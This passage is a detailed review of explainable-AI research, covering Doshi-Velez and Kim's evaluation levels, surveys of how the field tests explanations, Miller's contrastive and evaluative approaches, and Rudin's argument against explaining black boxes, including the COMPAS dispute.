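One popular proxy is sparsity, which usually means that a model uses few features. Counting features is quick and gives everyone the same number, but it can't show whether people do better with sparser models. Unless they do, sparsity isn't evidence of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate after experiments on people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

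Without that validation, researchers might optimise a number that makes no difference to any reader, or even make the explanation worse. The auditor's surrogate is shorter than the lender's rule, so a procedure that scored explanations only on brevity would rank it higher.

Doshi-Velez and Kim later helped run such a validation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to use rules about which meals and medicines suited fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. New concepts slowed people down the most, by around 20 seconds, compared with around 10 for length and a few at most for repetition. People were also faster when a concept was left unnamed within a long line than when it had a name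 and a line of its own. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, possibly because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

Validating every proxy for every task would take a huge number of experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine the results as a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each entry is how well people do the task with that method. One entry might be how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

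They hoped that a few underlying factors would explain most of the matrix. *Matrix factorisation*, a technique that recommendation systems use to guess how someone would rate a film they haven't seen, could then help to predict the missing entries. It assigns a short list of numbers u to each task and another list v to each method, and approximates the entry for task i and method j as

u_i1 × v_j1 + u_i2 × v_j2 + …

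with one term for each factor. In an invented example with a single factor, rule lists improve accuracy by 8 percentage points in bedside diagnosis and 4 points in moderating social media posts. If showing similar past cases improves bedside diagnosis by 6 points, we would expect it to improve moderation by 3, since the first method was half as helpful there.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also guess at the factors. Bedside diagnosis and moderation could have similar needs because both require a quick decision about one case, whereas a scientist looking for patterns in a large biological data set may have days. The user's expertise could also matter, as could the location and severity of the incompleteness. For methods, they suggest the kind of units in an explanation (such as raw features or typical examples), the number of units and how they combine. Cheap experiments on simplified tasks could test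 each of these guesses.

To fill in the matrix, Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of realistic problems with experts ready to take part. One collection could contain possible cases of loan discrimination in which the system has to help a lawyer decide.

### Objections to testing on people

An obvious objection is that tests on people are slow and expensive, and researchers who have run them agree. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes realistic evaluation as important but hard, and the user studies involved as time-consuming. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and excluded more than half, mostly for failing practice questions.

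Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that a machine-learning researcher may not have the resources to recruit and pay participants and get ethical approval. They respond that the evidence only has to match the claim. A researcher who finds a better way to fit sparse models need not test them on people if others have already shown that sparsity helps. One who claims to help doctors should test that claim with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

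This makes most research practical, but only if the simpler tests predict the results of the more demanding ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a case where they didn't. People who had to predict a simulated AI's judgments about the fat content of meals preferred one style of explanation, while people who used the AI to make their own judgments preferred another. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to read explanations they would otherwise skim. One experiment on meals doesn't discredit every simplified task, but it does mean that researchers have to check each one against the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already listed the design of good simplified tasks as an open problem.

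Another objection is that people may favor an explanation because it is persuasive. This is a serious problem for forced choice and satisfaction ratings, which have no wrong answers. It is less serious for forward simulation or a real diagnosis, where the experimenter can check whether the answers are correct.

In their 2021 article, Kim and Doshi-Velez note that many methods for producing saliency maps give similar maps for a trained network and for one that makes random predictions. They think researchers were slow to notice this partly because the maps showed what people expected to see. They propose more experiments on people to find out which explanations help them spot faults.

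More experiments would help, but they can't replace a test of faithfulness, because people can predict most of the lender's decisions even from the auditor's surrogate. The three levels rank evaluations by how closely they involve people and real tasks, and none requires checking whether the explanation is faithful.

### How far researchers followed the programme

Nine years later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined how researchers in the field support their claims. The ten authors include Rudin and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who has helped to develop interpretable models and to expose weaknesses in post hoc methods. They searched the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language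 model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then kept the papers that were mainly about explaining models. That left 617 papers, and the language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They found that:

- 77% proposed a new method.
- 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful.
- 11% included a user study.
- 11% gave any formal definition of what they meant by interpretability or explainability.

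To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). The sample is small, out of more than 12,000 answers, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the low figures. If the model had wrongly marked 5% of the papers without a user study as having one, and missed none of the real ones, the true share would be about 6% rather than 11%.

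The questions also covered only what each paper claimed, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness as well as good ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the period as 2023–2024, but their detailed results include ICLR 2025 and leave out ICLR 2023. They criticize post hoc methods, yet the language model classified about half of the papers as mainly about inherently interpretable models and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanations. The figures are therefore probably better evidence about the field as a whole than about post hoc research.

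Other counts of user studies vary widely but are also low. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed that 128, or 0.7%, tested their methods on people. They only read papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they must have missed many studies, and 0.7% is best read as a minimum. They cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to papers published in 2025 at a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference, the share with user studies was also close to one in five.

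Existing user studies are often weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of their 128 papers didn't report the number of participants, and that many just asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad one. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, reviewed 607 papers with user studies. Most didn't compare their explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but convey nothing useful. Most were also far removed from real users and their work.

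### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Their main results exclude the nine of 43 respondents who had used only inherently interpretable models. Although they call the respondents researchers and practitioners, about 70% of the remaining 34 worked in academia.

Fifteen of the 34 people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four had run a user study. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, the same mistake that hid the problem with saliency maps. When choosing a method, 18 people considered ease of use or good documentation, and only 10 considered whether rigorous research supported it.

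Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, since people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. They also cite earlier research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about tools they had misunderstood.

### What Moshkovitz and colleagues propose

They want authors to state exactly what they are trying to explain and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They also want authors to test faithfulness in a way that suits the purpose, identify a real application, and evaluate the explanation there with its intended users. Where this is impractical, they would accept an automatic measure that researchers have validated against people's performance on that task. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule for proxies, but stricter, because researchers may not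 assume that a property such as sparsity is useful everywhere. They judge an explanation by whether people do the task better with it, not by whether people find it plausible or satisfying.

They don't want to stop work on new methods, and they exempt research on the internals of networks when its main aim is scientific. They also respond to three alternative views:

- *The field is too immature for foundations.* Many current methods are misleading, so it may be better to discard them than to build theories about them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations, which future methods will need too.
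- *New methods bring quicker benefits.* They reply that sound principles will save more effort in the long run. Their own survey gives this objection some support, since most respondents reported benefits now, though self-reports are the kind of evidence they distrust.
- *Foundations can come later.* Deep learning worked long before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress in rising scores on shared benchmarks, while explainability researchers have no comparable signal.

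The last reply is the most persuasive, because trial and error only works if people can recognise an error. For the same reason, the lack of a shared benchmark is the most urgent gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for collections of realistic test problems in 2017. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues still list as an open problem the question of what the field's equivalent would be to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that became a standard test for image recognition.

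## Miller's case for modelling AI explanations on human ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted new experiments to find out which explanations help people. Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that psychologists had been running experiments on explanation for decades and philosophers had been arguing about it for much longer. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 preprint published in a journal in 2019, he surveyed over 250 publications from these fields and drew lessons for the designers of AI systems.

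Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He and two co-authors made the same charge in *Explainable AI* (2017), whose subtitle warns of "inmates running the asylum". Miller explains in a talk abstract in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) that the phrase comes from Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves rather than their users. Similarly, the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to others. Miller and his co-authors examined a small sample of papers on explainable AI and found that researchers typically didn't cite or build on work from the social sciences.

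Miller limits his survey to everyday explanations, which are about why a particular thing happened. He also separates finding the causes of an event from explaining it. The trace from Swartout's digitalis program listed causes, but the physician had to make an explanation out of them.

### Contrast and foils

Miller's most important finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls the alternative the *foil*, a term from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, whose work on interpretability Miller also uses). People often leave the foil unspoken. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

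Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in pictures. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. If the user had asked why a fly was not a beetle, the number of legs would not have helped, since both have six. In Miller's table of five features, flies and beetles differ only in the number of eyes (five and two).

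This view departs from an older one in philosophy. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions at the time. The lender could explain the refusal this way, since its rule and the applicant's figures (an income of 3 and two missed payments) together imply it. But the deduction would be the same whatever foil she had in mind. Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept the deductive model as an account of everyday explanation. David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which leaves open which information to give. Peter Lipton answered that we should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

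Suppose the applicant asks, "Why was I refused rather than approved like my neighbour?" As with her feature attribution, the answer depends on the comparison. If the neighbour has no missed payments, the lender should cite both income and missed payments when the neighbour's income is 5, but income alone when it is 9. In both cases the neighbour has a higher income and fewer missed payments than the applicant, so listing the differences would give the same answer. The lender has to work out which differences affected the decision.

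In one of the experiments that support this finding, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The people describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that distinguished one category from another. But Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all why-questions have a foil. They argue that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and want the whole chain of causes.

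A system also has to work out which foil the user has in mind. It can't simply compare the outcome with its absence, because Peter Lipton showed that explaining why something happened rather than not happening requires citing all of its causes. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default. A system that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it. This default is sensible, but it gives the system's designer some control over the answer. A lender that always used a high earner as the foil would never have to mention missed payments.

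### How people select causes

A contrast often leaves too many causes to include in an explanation. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the five features in Miller's table, but the program's explanation mentions only legs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes how people choose one or two causes from a long list and the biases that affect their choice.

In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in another he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined themselves as his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo whichever of his actions was unusual. When they imagined themselves as the teenager's relatives, they more often undid something the teenager had done.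 By one psychologist's count, the story contains over 20 events and 30 causes, though it is only a few paragraphs long.

People also favour deliberate actions. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who got home too late to save his wife. He had stopped at a bar, and three events outside his control had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly mentally undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

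These experiments show which causes people mention, but not that those causes are the best choices. Suppose many of the lender's applicants have an income of 3 but few have missed two payments. Someone who looked for the unusual fact would blame the missed payments even when comparing the applicant with the neighbour who earns 9, although the missed payments made no difference in that comparison. A system that copied this habit would therefore need to rule out irrelevant causes first.

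### Causes and probabilities

Miller also concludes that causes explain better than statistics do. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. She wants to know what she did wrong, or at least why everyone's marks were so low.

He supports this mainly with examples like the exam. The experiments he cites mostly address whether people prefer the most probable explanation. Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or a combination of diseases. People preferred the single disease. The preference weakened when she gave them figures showing that the combination was more likely, but they chose the combination only when it was much more likely. This is good evidence that people like simple explanations, but it doesn't directly compare causal explanations with statistical ones.

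Miller doesn't think systems should ignore probability, and a statistic can be a good explanation when it is itself a cause. When the user asks how the arthropod program knows that spiders have eight legs, the program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. This is reasonable because the pattern in the data caused the program to learn the rule. "People with low incomes default more often" might explain why the lender adopted its rule, but an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her also needs to hear that her income was too low.

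### Explanation as conversation

The last of Miller's four findings is that explanations are social. People adapt them to what they think the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a report about a boy named George, who had assaulted someone at school. Some participants then explained the assault to a person who knew about George, and others to a person who knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to pick a cause the listener hadn't heard about.

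Miller connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which include saying only what you believe, saying as much as necessary and no more, and being relevant. Listeners expect speakers to follow these rules, so irrelevant details can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger had people predict the grades of a student named David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. In a later study, this effect disappeared when participants knew the researchers had chosen the facts at random. A lender that sent the applicant a score for every item on her form might therefore distract her from the two that mattered.

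Users should also be able to ask follow-up questions. The arthropod program's user asks three more after the first answer. The last is why the program didn't consider an octopus, and the reason is that it only classifies arthropods. Miller notes that some explanation systems from the expert-systems era kept track of what the user knew, but most newer research had not yet addressed this kind of interaction.

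### The danger of convincing but false explanations

The main objection to modelling AI explanations on human ones is that people may accept an explanation that misdescribes the model. Miller sometimes invites this worry in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, as when he writes that if the goal is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better, at least when we want the listener to "act in some positive way".

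*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user. Even limiting an explanation to a length people can read makes it persuasive in this sense. Herman measures the match by comparing outputs, so a descriptive explanation may have high fidelity without being faithful.

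Herman worries that testing explanations on people rewards persuasion. If users have a mistaken idea of the model, an explanation that fits that idea may score better than an accurate one. Researchers publish the methods that score best and build later methods on them, so the field could come to favour persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

One of Herman's remedies is to build the most accurate explanation first and simplify it afterwards, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. Researchers can then check the accurate version without recruiting anyone. Another is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises. Herman proposes the term

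C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

where C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose we add this to the squared error between the explanation and the model, and consider an applicant with an income of 9 and three missed payments. The lender approves (1), but the user expects a refusal (0). The prediction p that minimises (1 − p)² + C × p² is 1/(1 + C). If C is 0, the explanation correctly predicts approval. If C is 1, it predicts 0.5, halfway between what the lender does and what the user believes. An explicit term at least lets researchers see how much accuracy they are giving up.

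In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness to the language-processing system it explains. They argued that researchers should not use people's judgements of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. Someone who reads the auditor's surrogate can judge whether it sounds like a lending policy, but can't tell from reading it whether it matches this lender's policy.

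In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter compared most explanation methods to scientific models rather than everyday explanations. A scientific model can be useful despite being only approximately true, provided its users know where it fails. The auditor's surrogate is useful in this way if the auditor knows that it fails for high earners with missed payments. But an applicant who is given it as the reason for her refusal would not know that it has limits.

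Miller could reply that none of his four findings requires false explanations. Someone can choose one or two causes from a list of true ones, and Grice's rules forbid saying what you believe to be false. Miller also calls truth necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. On this view, the system should first find out what caused its decision and then choose what to say, as it does in both answers about the neighbours.

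The reply works for the lender because we know its rule, but it is much weaker for a neural network, where finding the causes is the hard part. Miller assumes that a system explaining its own decision can identify the causes with certainty, but he also recommends giving it a separate, simpler model of itself for producing explanations, which may be only an approximation. His truth condition would also let in some plausible falsehoods, because a footnote says it covers facts "either true or considered likely by the explainee" (the person receiving the explanation). To answer the objection, he would need to drop the second half of that definition and require a test of faithfulness before the system selects anything.

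### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller makes a different criticism of the field, which also applies to some of his earlier advice. He asks the reader to imagine two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of over 100 people preferred Bluster.

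Like Bluster, most explainable AI recommends an answer and then justifies it. Miller now regards the usual form of contrastive explanation as persuasive too, because it tells users why the recommended option beats the alternatives but not why an alternative might be right. He cites research in which people ignored explanations or followed wrong recommendations despite them.

In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the user chooses which options to examine and sees the evidence for and against each. The system may narrow down the options first, but it doesn't necessarily recommend one. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion, and the system reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour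 count against it.

Miller bases this on research into how experts make decisions. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller keeps his four earlier findings, since evidence, like explanations, can be contrastive, selective, causal and interactive. He intends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions where an accountable person has time to think. He admits that using it will probably take more effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. It helps the person making the decision. A loan officer could use it to assess an application, but an applicant who has been refused would still need an explanation.

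Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal version of evaluative AI in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, a position paper that sets out a research agenda. They would build it on computational argumentation, which represents how arguments support or attack one another. They also imagine several systems with different sources and styles of reasoning debating the options.

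### Tests of evaluative AI

In an early test with encouraging results, Le, Miller and colleagues (*Towards the New XAI*, 2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. Le and colleagues measured evidence by the logarithm of how many times more common a feature is under one hypothesis than under the others. For example, if 60% of high-priced houses were new but only 20% of the rest were, being new would count as log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of a high price.

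| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The group that saw evidence for every price took no longer than the others and had the best Brier score, which penalises people for being confident when they are wrong or doubtful when they are right. However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, showing people the model's prediction would lead to fewer mistaken agreements and disagreements in total once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Evidence can also mislead, as in a follow-up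 experiment where everyone who saw the evidence for every price got one house wrong because the evidence pointed to the wrong answer.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People with only evidence took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation.

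Benk and Miller argue that people with similar accuracy can decide differently. Suppose one person accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones, while another accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones. If half the themes are real, they are right 69% and 67% of the time, but the second person needs less evidence to accept a theme. In a criminal investigation, that would mean more false accusations. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people need with the formula c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of real themes accepted, F is the share of false themes accepted, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A lower c means that people need less evidence.

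Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. This fits Miller's view that recommendations influence how people weigh evidence, but the gap of 0.10 between evidence alone and a recommendation alone is less than twice the standard error of the recommendation's effect (0.06). The estimated baseline was 1.16, where 0 is neutral, so people without help were reluctant to say that a theme was present. Recommendations made them less reluctant, and whether that is harmful depends on whether a false alarm is worse than a miss.

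People may look at evidence even when the AI's recommendation isn't hidden. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with an AI's prediction, an explanation and the supporting documents all in view. About two-thirds opened every document, and people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. They may have been more willing to read the documents because these were beside the claim rather than behind a link to another site.

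## Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Miller's evaluative AI keeps the model and changes what people see alongside it, whereas Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to replace the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should make important decisions with inherently interpretable models, not black boxes with explanations attached. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019.

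Rudin's argument covers high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, and troubleshooting a model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which takes the same position, contrasts high-stakes decisions with the low-stakes tasks on which machine learning developed, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements.

Rudin doesn't offer a general definition of interpretability, because she thinks each field needs its own. She usually calls a model interpretable when its designers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or to fit something they know about the subject, such as that a higher income shouldn't hurt a loan applicant. When the data consist of named features such as income, it often helps if the model uses only a few, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Counting features makes no sense for photographs, which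 have thousands of pixels. For those, Rudin and her colleagues built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures.

A black box can be complicated or secret, and the two cause different problems. If a complicated model is public, people at least know which features it uses. If a simple model is secret, outsiders may not even be able to submit test cases to it. An owner who wants to keep a model secret also has a reason to make it complicated, because competitors could work out a very simple model from its outputs, as would probably soon happen with the lender's rule.

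### The argument from imperfect fidelity

Rudin claims that "explanations must be wrong". By an explanation she means a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box. We could throw the black box away and keep the explanation.
2. An explanation of a real black box must therefore differ from it somewhere.
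3. Users can't tell where, so they can't trust the explanation in any particular case.
4. If they can't trust the explanation, they can't trust the black box either.

Rudin uses "perfect fidelity" and "completely faithful" interchangeably. The two trees for the lender's rule showed that they mean different things, but this doesn't damage her argument, because a readable model that always gives the same answers as the black box could replace it, whether or not it works the same way.

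The argument fails for explanations that cover less than the whole model. The statement "An income of 8 would have led to approval" is true of the refused applicant, but it leaves a lot out. It can't replace the lender's rule because it gives no guidance about other applicants.

Rudin herself recommends explanations like this in an appendix. She imagines a lender whose model refuses a loan if any one of several conditions holds. One is that the client has at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. If a client meets that condition, the lender can show her it alone, even if the model contains hundreds of others, because it justifies the refusal whatever else is in her file.

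The lender in the appendix knows that the explanation is true because it comes straight from the model. With a black box, someone has to check the explanation from the outside. A single counterfactual is easy to check if the auditor can resubmit the application with an income of 8. A claim about all possible applicants, such as "the lender refuses everyone with an income below 4", is much harder to check, because a model with 130 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹³⁰ possible cases, or about 10³⁹. The claim that "explanations must be wrong" is therefore too strong. It is more accurate to say that a readable account of everything a black box does will be wrong somewhere, and that a more limited account needs checking.

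To illustrate why users can't trust explanations, Rudin takes a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and concludes that a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. The share could be well over a tenth, because two models can produce the same output for different reasons. When the outputs differ, the surrogate's explanation is certainly wrong, because it accounts for a decision that the black box didn't make. When they agree, the explanation may still be wrong. For example, the lender and the auditor's surrogate both approve someone with an income of 9 and no missed payments. According to the surrogate, the lender would have rejected this person if they had missed two payments, which is false.

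However, users who can see both the model's output and the explanation's can easily find where they differ and discard the explanation in those cases. Comparing outputs won't reveal when an explanation gives the wrong reasons for a matching output, and neither will any measure of fidelity. The 10% disagreement rate therefore doesn't measure this danger.

The last step in Rudin's argument is the weakest, because a flawed explanation doesn't mean the model is flawed, and people can have other grounds for trusting it. Doshi-Velez and Kim, for example, accepted aircraft collision avoidance without explanations because of its record in real use. It follows only that an unreliable explanation gives people no extra reason to trust the model.

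An unreliable explanation can also help people find faults. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. This is in tension with her warning that an incomplete explanation may not help with troubleshooting. Her argument is stronger for high-stakes decisions than for troubleshooting, because an engineer can test what an explanation suggests and a judge or loan applicant usually can't.

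### The COMPAS dispute

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether people released from prison will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate might reproduce many of the predictions but give the incorrect explanation that people are "predicted to be arrested because they are black".

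She thinks the investigative news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a set of risk scores that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS and now trades as equivant, keeps the calculation secret. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* used the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to argue that the scores were biased against black defendants.

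Some of ProPublica's evidence came from a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the others stay the same. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the outcome is whether a defendant received a medium or high score, and the factors are race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later ones, the regression estimates an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 26% chance if he is black. ProPublica's claim that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score comes from this difference.

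Rudin objects that ProPublica treated its regression as if it revealed what COMPAS computes. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of the real formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If that were right, people with no criminal history and the lowest-risk answers would fall on a straight line in a plot of score against age. Instead, the lower edge of the plot was bent, falling by 0.056 points a year up to the age of about 33, 0.032 up to about 50, and 0.021 after that. When they subtracted this effect of age, they found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

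This is weaker than showing that COMPAS ignores race. They had no data on the 22 questions about work, education and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't verify their hypotheses. They also criticise ProPublica for assuming that the score changes linearly with age, but ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands.

The age bands are still crude. The regression treats a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old as the same age, but on the reconstructed curve the 25-year-old scores about 0.8 points higher with the same record. If black defendants in this band were younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

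ProPublica never claimed that COMPAS takes race as an input. *Machine Bias* states that race is not one of the 137 questions. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes the regression as a search for a link between race and high scores that the other factors couldn't explain. But ProPublica had also written that its test "isolated the effect of race", which a regression can't show when it lacks many of the model's inputs. Rudin is right to criticize that inference, though she makes ProPublica's claim sound more definite than it was.

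ProPublica's best-known finding didn't rely on the regression at all. It came from counting the scores that turned out to be wrong:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

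ProPublica emphasised the unequal error rates in the top two rows. The full title of equivant's *Response to ProPublica* indicates that the company's defence was "predictive parity", meaning that a high score is about equally reliable for both groups, as in the bottom row. The company "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, the criminologists whom Rudin cites, also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show bias.

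Both sides' figures are correct for these data, and arithmetic explains how. In any group, the share of non-reoffenders who get a higher rating equals

(reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong higher ratings ÷ right higher ratings) × (share of reoffenders rated higher)

In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the first term is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. Even if the other two terms were the same for both groups, black non-reoffenders would be 1.6 times as likely as white ones to get a higher rating. A score can't be fair in both Northpointe's sense and ProPublica's unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

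Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had kept too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the figures in the bottom row but barely affects the error rates.

Ignoring race would not by itself make a score fair either. Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?* accepts that ProPublica's methods have problems, but points out that inputs such as past arrests may reflect racially unequal policing.

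The dispute supports Rudin's complaint about secrecy better than her complaint about complexity. If Northpointe had published its formula, anyone could have checked whether it included race, and Rudin believes the formula would then count as interpretable. ProPublica did publish its data and code, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) acknowledge in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they could find the flaws in its analysis only because it did.

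### Summaries and trends

Rudin proposes calling approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of "explanations". For example, "You got a high score because you are black" is a claim about the model's reason, whereas "Black defendants tend to get higher scores than white defendants of a similar age and record" describes a trend, which can be true even if race is not an input. With this wording, much of her objection to ProPublica's regression would no longer apply.

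Rudin's new terms, such as "trend", suit surrogate models but not every method called a post hoc explanation. A saliency map computed from a network's own gradients doesn't describe a trend across many predictions, and neither does a counterfactual about one applicant. A trend is also a poor answer to a defendant who wants to know about her own score, which is probably one reason Rudin insists on the term.

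### Problems in use

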